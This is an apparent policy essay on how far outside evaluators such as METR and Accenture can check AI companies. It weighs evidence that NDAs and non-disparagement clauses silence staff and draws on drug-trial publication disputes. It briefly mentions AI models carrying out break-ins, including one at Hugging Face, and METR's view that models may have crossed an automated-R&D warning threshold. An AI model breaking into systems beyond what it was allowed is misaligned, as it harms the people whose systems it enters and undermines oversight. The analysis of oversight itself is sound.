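METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording, which would have made the disagreement much harder to follow. Its decision not to is some evidence that it was not using its power to redact simply to avoid embarrassment.

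METR's disagreement about models that existed in mid-July became public in November, nearly four months later. If AI is speeding up research as much as METR thinks, Anthropic may have had a noticeably more capable model by then. METR needed some of that time to do the work, but a warning about a threshold would be more useful if the evaluator could publish it in a paragraph as soon as it was reasonably sure.

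### Whether the October terms applied

In its October announcement, Anthropic promised narrow redactions, but METR wrote in both November documents that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same agreement.

METR began the acceleration work on 12 August, a month before Amodei made his promise and two months before the announcement, and it probably didn't have nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, although Brinsa notes that METR still got more access than it expected. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

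The last two weeks of the work overlapped with the new arrangement, and METR applied its October approach to transparency to the finished report. Some people may have worked on both. Most likely, an earlier agreement set Anthropic's redaction rights, while METR's newer policy determined how METR told readers about the redactions.

The November report therefore shows neither that Anthropic broke its October promise nor that the promise works. The promise will be tested when the embedded team publishes something that Anthropic would prefer to remove but has no listed ground for removing. Even then, a broad reading of "commercially sensitive" could lead to much the same redactions as before, so Anthropic and METR should publish the exact wording of the grounds for redaction.

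### Is METR independent enough?

A month before the embedded team started, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges wrote that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

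METR refuses money from AI companies, which gives it some protection against financial pressure. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive a dispute with any one company. METR says its conflict of interest policy also commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in the assessments they affect.

None of this addresses the concern about friendships. An evaluator who doesn't need Anthropic's money may still dislike writing that a friend's work is careless. Disclosing the friendship warns readers, but they still have to guess how much it affected the assessment. METR could deal with the worst cases by excluding anyone with close personal ties to a company's staff from assessing that company, and reporting how many people it had excluded. It could not exclude everyone who knows somebody at a laboratory, because the people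 who understand these systems best have often worked together.

Gyges is right about the numbers. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so the six people at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that staff. If Google, Meta and OpenAI each wanted a team of the same size, METR would have one person left for everything else. Money alone won't solve this quickly, because new evaluators need skills that AI companies pay very well for. Agreements with several groups, like OpenAI's, make more sense than relying on METR alone.

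Embedded evaluators lack the authority of bank examiners. A bank examiner works for the government. The bank can't remove her, and the regulator can order it to change what it does. METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation and can't stop a training run or a release. Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but such a pledge doesn't require a company to keep a particular evaluator it has come to dislike.

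METR can, however, say publicly that it disagrees with Anthropic, as it did about the warning threshold. American bank examination reports are confidential, and normally neither the examiner nor the bank may publish them. A public disagreement matters only if someone acts on it, but customers, investors and legislators can't act on one they never hear about. An evaluator chosen by a regulator, with METR's right to publish and a bank examiner's right to stay at the company, would be a stronger check than either.

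Gyges's answer is correct if a check must be able to stop Anthropic from doing something, but too harsh if making it harder for the company to describe its own risks favourably also counts as a check. METR did this in November, on a subject Anthropic's chief executive had himself raised, and one of the company's founders largely accepted METR's conclusion. A finding that threatened an important product would be a harder test for both METR and Anthropic.

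### Evaluators whom the company pays

Anthropic pays Accenture, which raises the more familiar problem of a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that the fee for an evaluation can't matter much to it. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. A damaging report could make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell Claude.

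The usual defence of AI companies paying their evaluators is that companies in other industries pay for their own inspections. Listed companies, for example, pay their auditors, and investors still find the audits useful. If only donors could fund evaluators, there would be very few evaluators, and donors also have their own opinions about AI. A large consulting company can also provide staff who have experience with ordinary audits, such as checking whether employees follow a written security procedure, which a small research group might do badly.

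Audited accounts are reliable partly because auditors are legally liable and a regulator can inspect their work. Without such rules, auditors' reports can be badly distorted when the company being audited pays for them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants polluted less.

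The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. But it suggests a practical reform in which AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to assign evaluators and repeat some of their tests. Accenture could then still do the work, but it would no longer have to please Anthropic as its customer.

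The same body could look for conflicts unrelated to fees. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took investment from Anthropic in its 2025 funding round. Anthropic, a main competitor of OpenAI, therefore has a financial interest in a company that now works inside OpenAI, and this might make OpenAI quicker to redact.

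## Measuring how much the agreements silence people

A researcher who decides not to give a warning leaves no record of the decision. If the public hears 10 warnings from AI staff in a year, outsiders can't tell whether the staff had 12 to give or 200. Redactions are easier to detect, because the evaluator can at least tell readers that the company removed something from the report.

Even a full list of unspoken warnings would not show how much silence the agreements caused, because people also keep quiet for other reasons. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews in which engineers readily identified risks in the systems they built but often lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them. Engineers can stay silent for those reasons without having signed an agreement. There may also be a chilling effect,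 in which fear of consequences keeps people silent, including about matters they are legally free to discuss.

Isolating the agreements' effect requires comparing people bound by them with similar people who are not, or comparing the same people before and after the rules change. Nobody appears to have done this at an AI company, but economists have done it elsewhere.

### Employer reviews after three states limited NDAs

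In 2019 and at the start of 2020, laws took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. The laws left trade secrets protected. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used them to find out what employees had been holding back on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. (They count non-disparagement clauses as NDAs too.)

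The same states were also adopting other measures against harassment, which may have improved workplaces and raised ratings, so comparing ratings before and after the laws would not have isolated the laws' effect. The economists therefore relied on differences in how common NDAs are across industries. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier draft, put the share of workers with an NDA at about 70% in finance and 41% in construction.

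Suppose that after California's law, ratings fall by 0.10 stars in finance and 0.02 in construction. A statewide change that affected both industries equally can't explain the 0.08 gap. If the gap is 0.02 in a state with no such law, perhaps because finance is having a bad year everywhere, the remaining 0.06 is the estimated effect of finance having more NDAs. The actual calculation covered 15 industries and all the states at once, using about 3.65 million reviews.

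The average rating fell by about 6%, or roughly a fifth of a star, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". If they had simply started writing longer reviews, both sections should have grown.

In the 2022 draft, reviewers became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title after the laws took effect, and the change was larger for reviews that mentioned harassment. This makes it unlikely that workplaces just happened to get worse at the same time, because people who had only become unhappier at work would have had no reason to reveal more about themselves.

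The draft also attributes 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. A law that nobody hears about might therefore have less effect.

Researchers have found similar changes outside Glassdoor. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that the press published more articles about affected companies after states weakened NDAs, and that the coverage was more negative. The increase was concentrated among large employers that the press already followed. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) found that whistleblowers prompted more federal safety inspections. Whistleblower reports are closer to safety warnings than online reviews are, because inspectors can investigate them.

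### Contracts that courts would not enforce

A clause can change what people do even if it has no legal force. The best evidence concerns noncompetes, which bar employees from joining or starting a competitor after they leave. Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce them.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used a nationally representative survey of 11,500 people in the labour force. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to avoid competitors, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. This is only a correlation, and employers may ask for noncompetes mostly from people who would have stayed anyway.

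Ignorance of the law is part of the explanation. In states that do not enforce noncompetes, about 70% of employees wrongly thought they were enforceable, according to a review in Jotwell of work by two of the same researchers. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told some employees whether their own clause was enforceable. The information changed their beliefs and what they said they would do, but the clause still seemed to influence whether they would take a new job. They may have felt bound by a promise, or feared a lawsuit even if they expected to win it.

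In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr randomly assigned noncompetes so they could measure the clause's effect rather than a correlation. They worked with two finance companies that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters on short contracts. Removing the clause raised workers' movement between the two companies by 36% to 52%. Every contract included an NDA, and the researchers found no evidence that more secrets leaked without the noncompete. Many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the companies contacted them after the job ended.

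An employer can therefore get much of the benefit of a clause by reminding people of it at the right time. This is a reason to doubt that Google's assurance about former DeepMind staff removes the effect of the lifelong ban in their contracts.

### How far these results apply to AI researchers

*Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020), another paper from the same survey, found that noncompetes are more common in highly skilled, highly paid jobs, and that only 10% of employees negotiate over them. So the basic finding, that people obey broad clauses and say less because of them, probably carries over to well-paid researchers at AI companies.

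The size of the effect on the average employee does not carry over to AI researchers. They should be harder to silence because they can afford lawyers, many could find another job within weeks, and they have learned a great deal about these agreements from the press since 2024. But they may have millions of dollars in equity to lose, and a specific warning is much easier to trace than a Glassdoor review because so few people know the facts behind it.

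Sockin and colleagues expected Glassdoor's anonymity to reduce the effect they measured, because it already gave reviewers some protection, though companies had filed more than 100 lawsuits to learn reviewers' identities. The effect might therefore be larger for a researcher who has to give her name.

The subject matter also differs, because the three state laws freed people to talk about unlawful conduct, and many AI dangers break no law. An employee who describes harassment gives away nothing a competitor could use, whereas describing a safety finding may reveal a trade secret. Even a critic of NDAs would therefore want AI employees to stay silent about some things. A 6% fall in ratings cannot be converted into a number of missing safety warnings.

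### Asking AI staff directly

The obvious alternative is a survey. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees with concerns, has designed one with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It has a five-minute core and an optional ten-minute extension, with questions about what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. Respondents do not have to name their employer. To catch impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions about the industry that outsiders would probably get wrong.

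AIWI has promised a report, but no results, sample size or response rate appear to be public. Larger surveys have not asked what researchers kept to themselves. For example, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes.

The response rate will matter greatly when AIWI's results come out, because people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid of surveys. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, 200 of whom have withheld a safety concern because of an agreement. If 5% of those 200 respond and 10% of the others do, the survey will show that 11% of staff withheld something, instead of the true 20%. If the 200 are angry and 30% of them respond, while the others still respond at 10%, it will show 43%.

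Survey researchers have a partial remedy called randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 260 of 400 people answer "yes", about 200 of those answers come from the coin. The other 60 or so come from the roughly 200 people who told the truth, or about 30% of them. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which is tolerable when no other figure exists. Frightened people may still refuse to take part, even though the method would protect them.

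In March 2024 TIME reported on a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone published excerpts of concerns that employees had shared privately on condition of anonymity, without naming their companies. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the study, called the project "a de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Some people therefore had worries they would not voice under their own names, but the study doesn't show how many or whether a contract was the reason.

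AIWI has also collected cases from public sources. It found 16 in which insiders at AI and large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, and compared them with six cases of named whistleblowers. AIWI concluded that anonymous reporting is now far more common than public disclosure. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AIWI selected the 22 cases from more than 70, and the named ones span many years and include people from Facebook and Tesla. More reporters covering AI would also produce more anonymous stories, even if staff were no more afraid than before.

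### People released from a clause

When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, it created something close to an experiment. If the agreements had been holding back criticism, more should have appeared afterwards. AIWI, relying on a LessWrong post, reports that over 500 former employees had been bound and that only five of them had publicly confirmed their release. The number released could be higher, since most people would have no reason to announce it.

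Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, was one of those who did. He wrote on X that he had signed only to keep his vested equity, and that he had not intended to criticise the company at the time. Less than two weeks after his release from the agreement, he signed the "Right to Warn" letter. A survey of departing staff would miss this sort of effect, because on his last day Hilton could honestly have said that the clause wasn't stopping him from saying anything.

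Nobody seems to have studied what the other 500 did. A researcher could collect their public statements from the year before the release and the year after, and compare them with statements by former staff of a company whose terms did not change. The researcher would have to leave out comments about the agreements, since the scandal gave everyone a new reason to criticise OpenAI. Continued silence would also be hard to interpret, because many of the 500 still had to keep company information confidential, and some still held equity that might lose value if they said something damaging.

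### The July letter and the autumn resignations

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 are some evidence against the view that fear keeps AI staff quiet. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signatory list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 867 of them with names. The total later passed 1,300.

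The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, in case the world ever needs them. NPR described the letter as a call for a slowdown, which is more than they asked for. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, published by thezvi, includes the full text and a rough count of who signed. Using headcounts from LinkedIn, it estimates that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three together.

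Those percentages are not a ranking of how free people feel, because employees who signed were mostly agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman, a leading proponent of faster AI development, had also shifted. The Hugging Face break-in rattled him, and he later told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

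Even so, 267 people, or 24% of those on the first day's list, withheld their names. In 2024, four of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld theirs. Five is a tiny sample, but one would expect the share to be higher for the earlier letter, because it criticised how the companies treated their own staff. Some of the 267 may have feared online abuse or visa trouble more than their employer.

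The resignations are better evidence of free speech, because the people who resigned did criticise their employers. In early September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but locked in a race. Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind in October. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) covered an earlier wave of resignations in February.

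Two people who still worked at Anthropic then supported Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, its alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Their willingness to write this shortly before the company's public share sale is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic's staff are afraid to express grim opinions.

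### Why alarm is easier to voice than a fact

Neither Hubinger nor Marks needed to reveal a confidential test result to make his point. Hubinger's 10% figure is close to the answer machine learning researchers gave in a public 2022 survey about losing control of AI. Marks cited break-ins by AI models that the companies had already disclosed. The comments that signatories attached to the July letter mention competition, the speed of progress and the lack of international agreements, and an outsider who followed the news could have written most of them.

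The anonymous cases in AIWI's collection are much more specific. In April 2025, for example, insiders revealed that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A customer or regulator can work out what to ask about next from details like these, but not from a general warning.

People have good reasons to sign a general warning but not to disclose a specific fact under their own names. An opinion about the future of AI breaks no confidentiality duty, and if a thousand people sign it together, punishing any of them is awkward. Disclosing a fact exposes the people who had access to it. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to identify employees who could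 have known the details.

The number of people who know something also affects whether the public hears about it. If 4% of 26,000 employees are willing to speak about a danger they all know about, the public will hear from about 1,000 of them. If only six people know a particular fact, and each has the same independent 4% chance of speaking, the chance that the public hears it is about 22%. If the risk of dismissal lowers each person's chance of speaking to 1%, the chance that the public hears the fact falls to about 6%. An agreement could therefore suppress nearly every specific warning even while many AI researchers were telling newspapers that they were worried.

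That calculation shows only that the two things are compatible. A company with little to hide would also produce general alarm and few specific disclosures. One way to look for suppression is to check whether the companies missing from public letters appear in anonymous reports. xAI was conspicuously absent from the July letter, according to thezvi, but it accounts for five of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases. This suggests suppression only weakly, because one of the five cases came from workers who label data, and xAI's researchers may simply disagree with the letter.

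### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, news and inspections after states limited NDAs | Broad NDAs suppress negative information in ordinary workplaces | How many safety findings AI staff withhold |
| Studies of unenforceable noncompetes | People may obey a clause that no court would enforce | Whether they treat a promise of silence the same way |
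| Surveys of AI staff | What staff believe is stopping them from speaking | The share silenced, if fear or anger affects who responds |
| Anonymous signatures and leaks | Some people will speak only without their names | How many stay silent even then, and whether a contract is the cause |
| Statements by people released from a clause | Whether criticism increases once the clause is gone | What the remaining confidentiality duty still holds back |
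| Public letters and resignations | Staff can voice general alarm, and some criticise their employers by name | Whether the same people would reveal a specific confidential danger |

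## Publication clauses in drug trial contracts and what they hid

Medical researchers have compiled lists of withheld results for some drugs, but AI safety has no such list. Drug testing resembles AI testing in important ways. A drug's maker pays for the trials, usually owns the data, and signs contracts with the investigators, the doctors and scientists who carry out the trials.

In medicine, however, ethics committees and regulators also keep records of trials. A research ethics committee must approve a trial's protocol, or written plan, before the trial enrols patients. Companies must also register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use as evidence for a new drug. The agency's files therefore include trials that no journal published. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, considers this the files' major advantage.

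### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Millions of people whose thyroid makes too little hormone take a synthetic replacement called levothyroxine. In the 1980s the brand Synthroid dominated the American market, partly because its maker, Flint Laboratories, claimed that other versions were not equivalent. In 1987 Flint asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to test the claim. She must have seemed a safe choice, because she had recently published a comparison of nine thyroid products that favoured Synthroid and one other brand.

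Under the contract Dong signed in May 1988, her data were confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The clause had no time limit. The university's own rules forbade such a veto and gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 if it wanted to file a patent. But the university did not require central review of every contract until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine. A university lawyer who read it after she signed told her it would not stop her from publishing and that UCSF would defend her, according to Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*.

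Dong's team gave patients Synthroid and three competing products in random order, each for at least six weeks. By the end of 1990 they had found that all four were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered similar amounts of the hormone into the blood at a similar rate. Company staff had inspected the study about three times a year and raised only small problems, but they raised large ones after seeing the results.

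*Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA), describes what followed. Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent four years criticising the choice of patients, the blood tests and the statistics, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor faults. JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date. A new university lawyer had decided that the clause was binding and that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. One author said the company had twice threatened to sue, which the company denied.

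Boots was selling its drug business at the time, and BASF bought it for $1.4 billion that March and made the business part of its subsidiary Knoll. A few months later, company scientists published a different analysis of Dong's data without crediting her team, concluding that the four products were not therapeutically equivalent. The clause restricted only Dong, so the company could publish her data.

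The Wall Street Journal reported the dispute in April 1996. Knoll's president told the newspaper he had "stopped a flawed study" that would have endangered patients. That November the FDA accused Knoll of breaking the law by using a short study in healthy volunteers to promote Synthroid without disclosing Dong's more relevant results. Knoll agreed to publication within weeks, and JAMA published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after Dong had her results. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the company apologised for suppressing the study but still called it poorly designed.

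Some of Knoll's scientific objections had merit. Rennie, who was JAMA's deputy editor and not a neutral party, conceded that average levels of one important hormone were similar on all four products but that levels varied in individual patients, so some doctors might hesitate to switch a patient who was doing well. That was a reason to publish the criticism next to the paper, as JAMA eventually did. Meanwhile, patients and insurers kept paying for the expensive brand. Dong's team estimated that switching to the alternatives could save Americans $356 million a year.

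The university changed its opinion of the risk between 1988 and 1995, although the wording of the clause stayed the same. University lawyers had reassured Dong that contracts like hers had never prevented publication. This may well have been true, but a sponsor has no reason to veto results it likes, so that record didn't show how a sponsor would treat results it disliked. The same caution applies to METR's informal understanding with OpenAI about how the company would use its power of approval.

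UCSF could have asked a judge to rule on the clause, but the researchers feared a long court case. The American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against asking the company to allow publication. One of Dong's co-authors, a distinguished member of the association, missed the debate partly because the clause barred him from discussing the study.

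### Nancy Olivieri's warning to patients

Dong's results mainly affected how much people spent, but Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, wanted to warn patients of a danger. The patients had thalassaemia, an inherited disease that requires regular transfusions, which gradually overload the liver and heart with iron. The standard drug removes the iron, but patients have to infuse it under the skin for hours at a time. Olivieri was testing a pill called deferiprone, and the Canadian company Apotex sponsored her work.

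She ran two trials for Apotex. The first was a randomized comparison of the two drugs. Its 1993 contract made all information secret until a year after the contract ended and required Apotex's written approval for any publication. The second trial followed patients on deferiprone for several years, and its 1995 contract had no confidentiality clause.

By early 1996, liver tests suggested that the pill was no longer controlling iron in 12 of 19 patients in the second trial. Apotex looked at the same data and thought about 75% of the patients were responding adequately. It asked Olivieri to rewrite her report to the hospital's ethics board as an interim summary of "variability in response". She refused but offered to send the board Apotex's letters along with her report. The board's chair told her to inform the patients, and on 20 May she submitted new consent forms that described the risk.

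Four days later Apotex stopped both trials, demanded its drug back from the hospital pharmacy and threatened to sue her if she disclosed anything. *The Olivieri Report*, from an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), points out that the finding came from the second trial, although only the first trial's contract had a clause that could have stopped her from talking about a risk.

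Apotex argued that Olivieri was wrong and would misinform patients. One of its vice-presidents wrote that, since the company disagreed with her, it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients". Two years later Apotex told regulators that it had ended the trials mainly because she had broken the protocol. The inquiry found this unconvincing because, until she submitted the new forms, the company had been negotiating to extend the first trial.

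Olivieri informed her patients and the regulators anyway, as Schafer (2020) recounts. In February 1997 she found signs that the drug might also worsen liver scarring, and she told them about that too, despite more legal warnings. Neither the hospital nor the university gave her effective support until 1999. The university was negotiating with Apotex over what would have been the largest donation in its history.

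A review commissioned by the hospital in 1998 blamed Olivieri for not reporting the second risk to the ethics board. The teachers' association's inquiry cleared her in 2001, but the association had helped fund her side of the dispute, and Apotex, the hospital and the university had declined to take part. The medical regulator's finding is therefore stronger evidence. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002) reports that Ontario's College of Physicians and Surgeons consulted an independent panel of experts, dismissed the hospital's complaints and called her decision to test patients' livers "commendable".

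The Varsity's *Olivieri saga ends with deal* (2002) reported that Olivieri settled with the hospital and the university in November 2002. Under a 2004 settlement, Apotex had to pay her $800,000 and she could not disparage the company or deferiprone. Apotex then refused to comply, saying she had already disparaged it. An appeal court found "very little evidence" of this in 2007 and ordered both sides to carry out the agreement, according to CAUT's *Apotex Inc a corporation above the courts*.

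In November 2008 Apotex sued Olivieri over a non-disparagement clause, so she was still in court more than 12 years after her warning. CAUT's *Apotex vs Olivieri* lists what the company counted as disparagement, including a Wikipedia entry about her, newspaper profiles and conferences she had attended. Apotex argued that she was responsible for other people's criticism if she had "acquiesced" in it. A month after suing her, the company appealed against another order to pay.

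Apotex's defense of the drug had some merit. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 and the FDA approved it in 2011, both only for patients whose existing treatment was unsuitable or insufficient. But Olivieri had a duty to warn patients whether or not she was later proved right. They had to decide whether to stay in a trial, and they could have read her warning together with Apotex's reasons for disagreeing.

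### How common the clauses were

Universities could have refused such clauses, but the University of Toronto's publication policy expressly allowed sponsors to delay publication for 12 months. The inquiry concluded that the university or the hospital would probably have approved Olivieri's contract if asked to review it.

Several teams have since studied how typical these terms were. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) did the same with newer trials in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) compared a larger set of protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada with the published papers. Mello and colleagues (2005) asked American medical schools which terms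 they would accept.

| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 company trials from 1994–95 and 44 from 2004 | Limits on publication in 40 (91%) and 41 (93%) |
| Mello and colleagues | 107 US medical schools, 2004 | About 85% would refuse to let a sponsor revise papers or decide whether to publish |
| Kasenda and colleagues | 647 protocols with company involvement, 2000–03 | 456 mentioned an agreement on publication; in 393 of these (86%) the company could veto or at least review papers |
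| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 trials with company involvement, 2012–13 | Limits in 29 of the 32 that companies fully sponsored (91%) |

These percentages do not show how many sponsors had a veto like Flint's. Kasenda and colleagues put vetoes and mere rights of review in one category because the wording was often too vague to tell them apart. Gøtzsche's team judged that the sponsor could have prevented publication in about half of the trials. In the newer Danish sample, the sponsor could delay a paper in 21 of the 42 trials, and in 13 the investigators had to comply with its comments.

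Counts based on protocols can also be too low, because a restriction may appear only in a separate contract. The protocol for Olivieri's first trial encouraged the investigators to publish and gave Apotex only the right to review their papers. Apotex's veto over publication was in another contract, which the ethics board had not approved.

The American survey measured what schools said they would accept, and Mello's team could not examine actual contracts. Its results look more reassuring than those of the other surveys, but they may not reflect what schools signed, since Dong signed a clause that UCSF's rules had forbidden. Half of the schools would let a company write the article about a trial, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*.

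A sponsor that controls a trial's data may not need a veto over publication. A doctor who can see only her own hospital's data may be allowed to publish the overall result but unable to calculate it. Duke Health reported that in a 2002 survey of medical schools by Duke University researchers, the median share of agreements guaranteeing authors access to all the data from a multi-hospital trial was 1%.

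Published papers seldom disclosed these terms. Kasenda and colleagues found 240 published trials whose protocols gave the company a veto or a right of review, and 177 of the papers (74%) did not mention it. Another 18 suggested that the authors had been free to publish. In the newer Danish sample, 30 trials had limits on publication, and none of the consent documents for participants mentioned them. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to read the files, so they could not publish detailed examples.

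### What the clauses may have hidden

The protocols do not show whether the clauses stopped results from being published. In Kasenda's sample, 61% of the trials with a veto or right of review led to a paper, compared with 72% of those without such limits. But only 39 trials had no such limits, too few to rule out chance, and investigators rather than companies sponsored most of them.

Turner and colleagues (2008) measured the missing results directly, although not the contracts. They took the 74 trials that companies had registered with the FDA for 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals. The counts below come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that summarises their study:

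| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Of the 51 trials that were published, 48 appeared positive, or 94%. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's files.

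Two distortions produced the gap between 51% and 94%. The FDA considered 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73%, so leaving out the unpublished trials raised the share from 51% to 73%. This is publication bias in the ordinary sense. Journals also presented as positive 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, which raised the share to 94%.

De Vries and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, show how a failed trial can be published as a success. They studied 105 antidepressant trials, including Turner's 74. The papers on ten of the negative trials left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. For example, if a drug improved sleep but failed to relieve depression overall, a paper might present sleep as the main outcome. Another five papers reported the main result properly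 but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Only ten of the 52 negative trials reached readers without either problem.

### How much of the gap contracts explain

The FDA's files show which trials were never published, but not why. A company may have refused permission, an investigator may have had no interest in writing up a failed trial, or an editor may have rejected the paper as dull.

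The second and third explanations can apply even when no drug company is involved. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments from a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, largely because researchers rarely wrote up the null ones. No drug company had any say over these experiments, so it would be a mistake to blame contracts for the whole difference between 51% and 94%.

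Some evidence suggests that sponsors helped keep trials unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials left unpublished ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 60% for sertraline (Zoloft) and 67% for bupropion. Editors' preferences alone do not easily explain such a wide range, because all the companies could submit papers to the same journals. But the study had only about six trials per drug, and some drugs may have had more negative results to leave out.

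Even where the sponsor was responsible for a trial going unpublished, it may never have used a publication clause. Company employees co-wrote 77% of the published company-sponsored trials in Kasenda's sample. If a company owns the data and its staff write the papers, it can leave a trial unpublished by not assigning anyone to write it up. No investigator is then refused permission to publish, so there is no dispute like Dong's for a newspaper to report.

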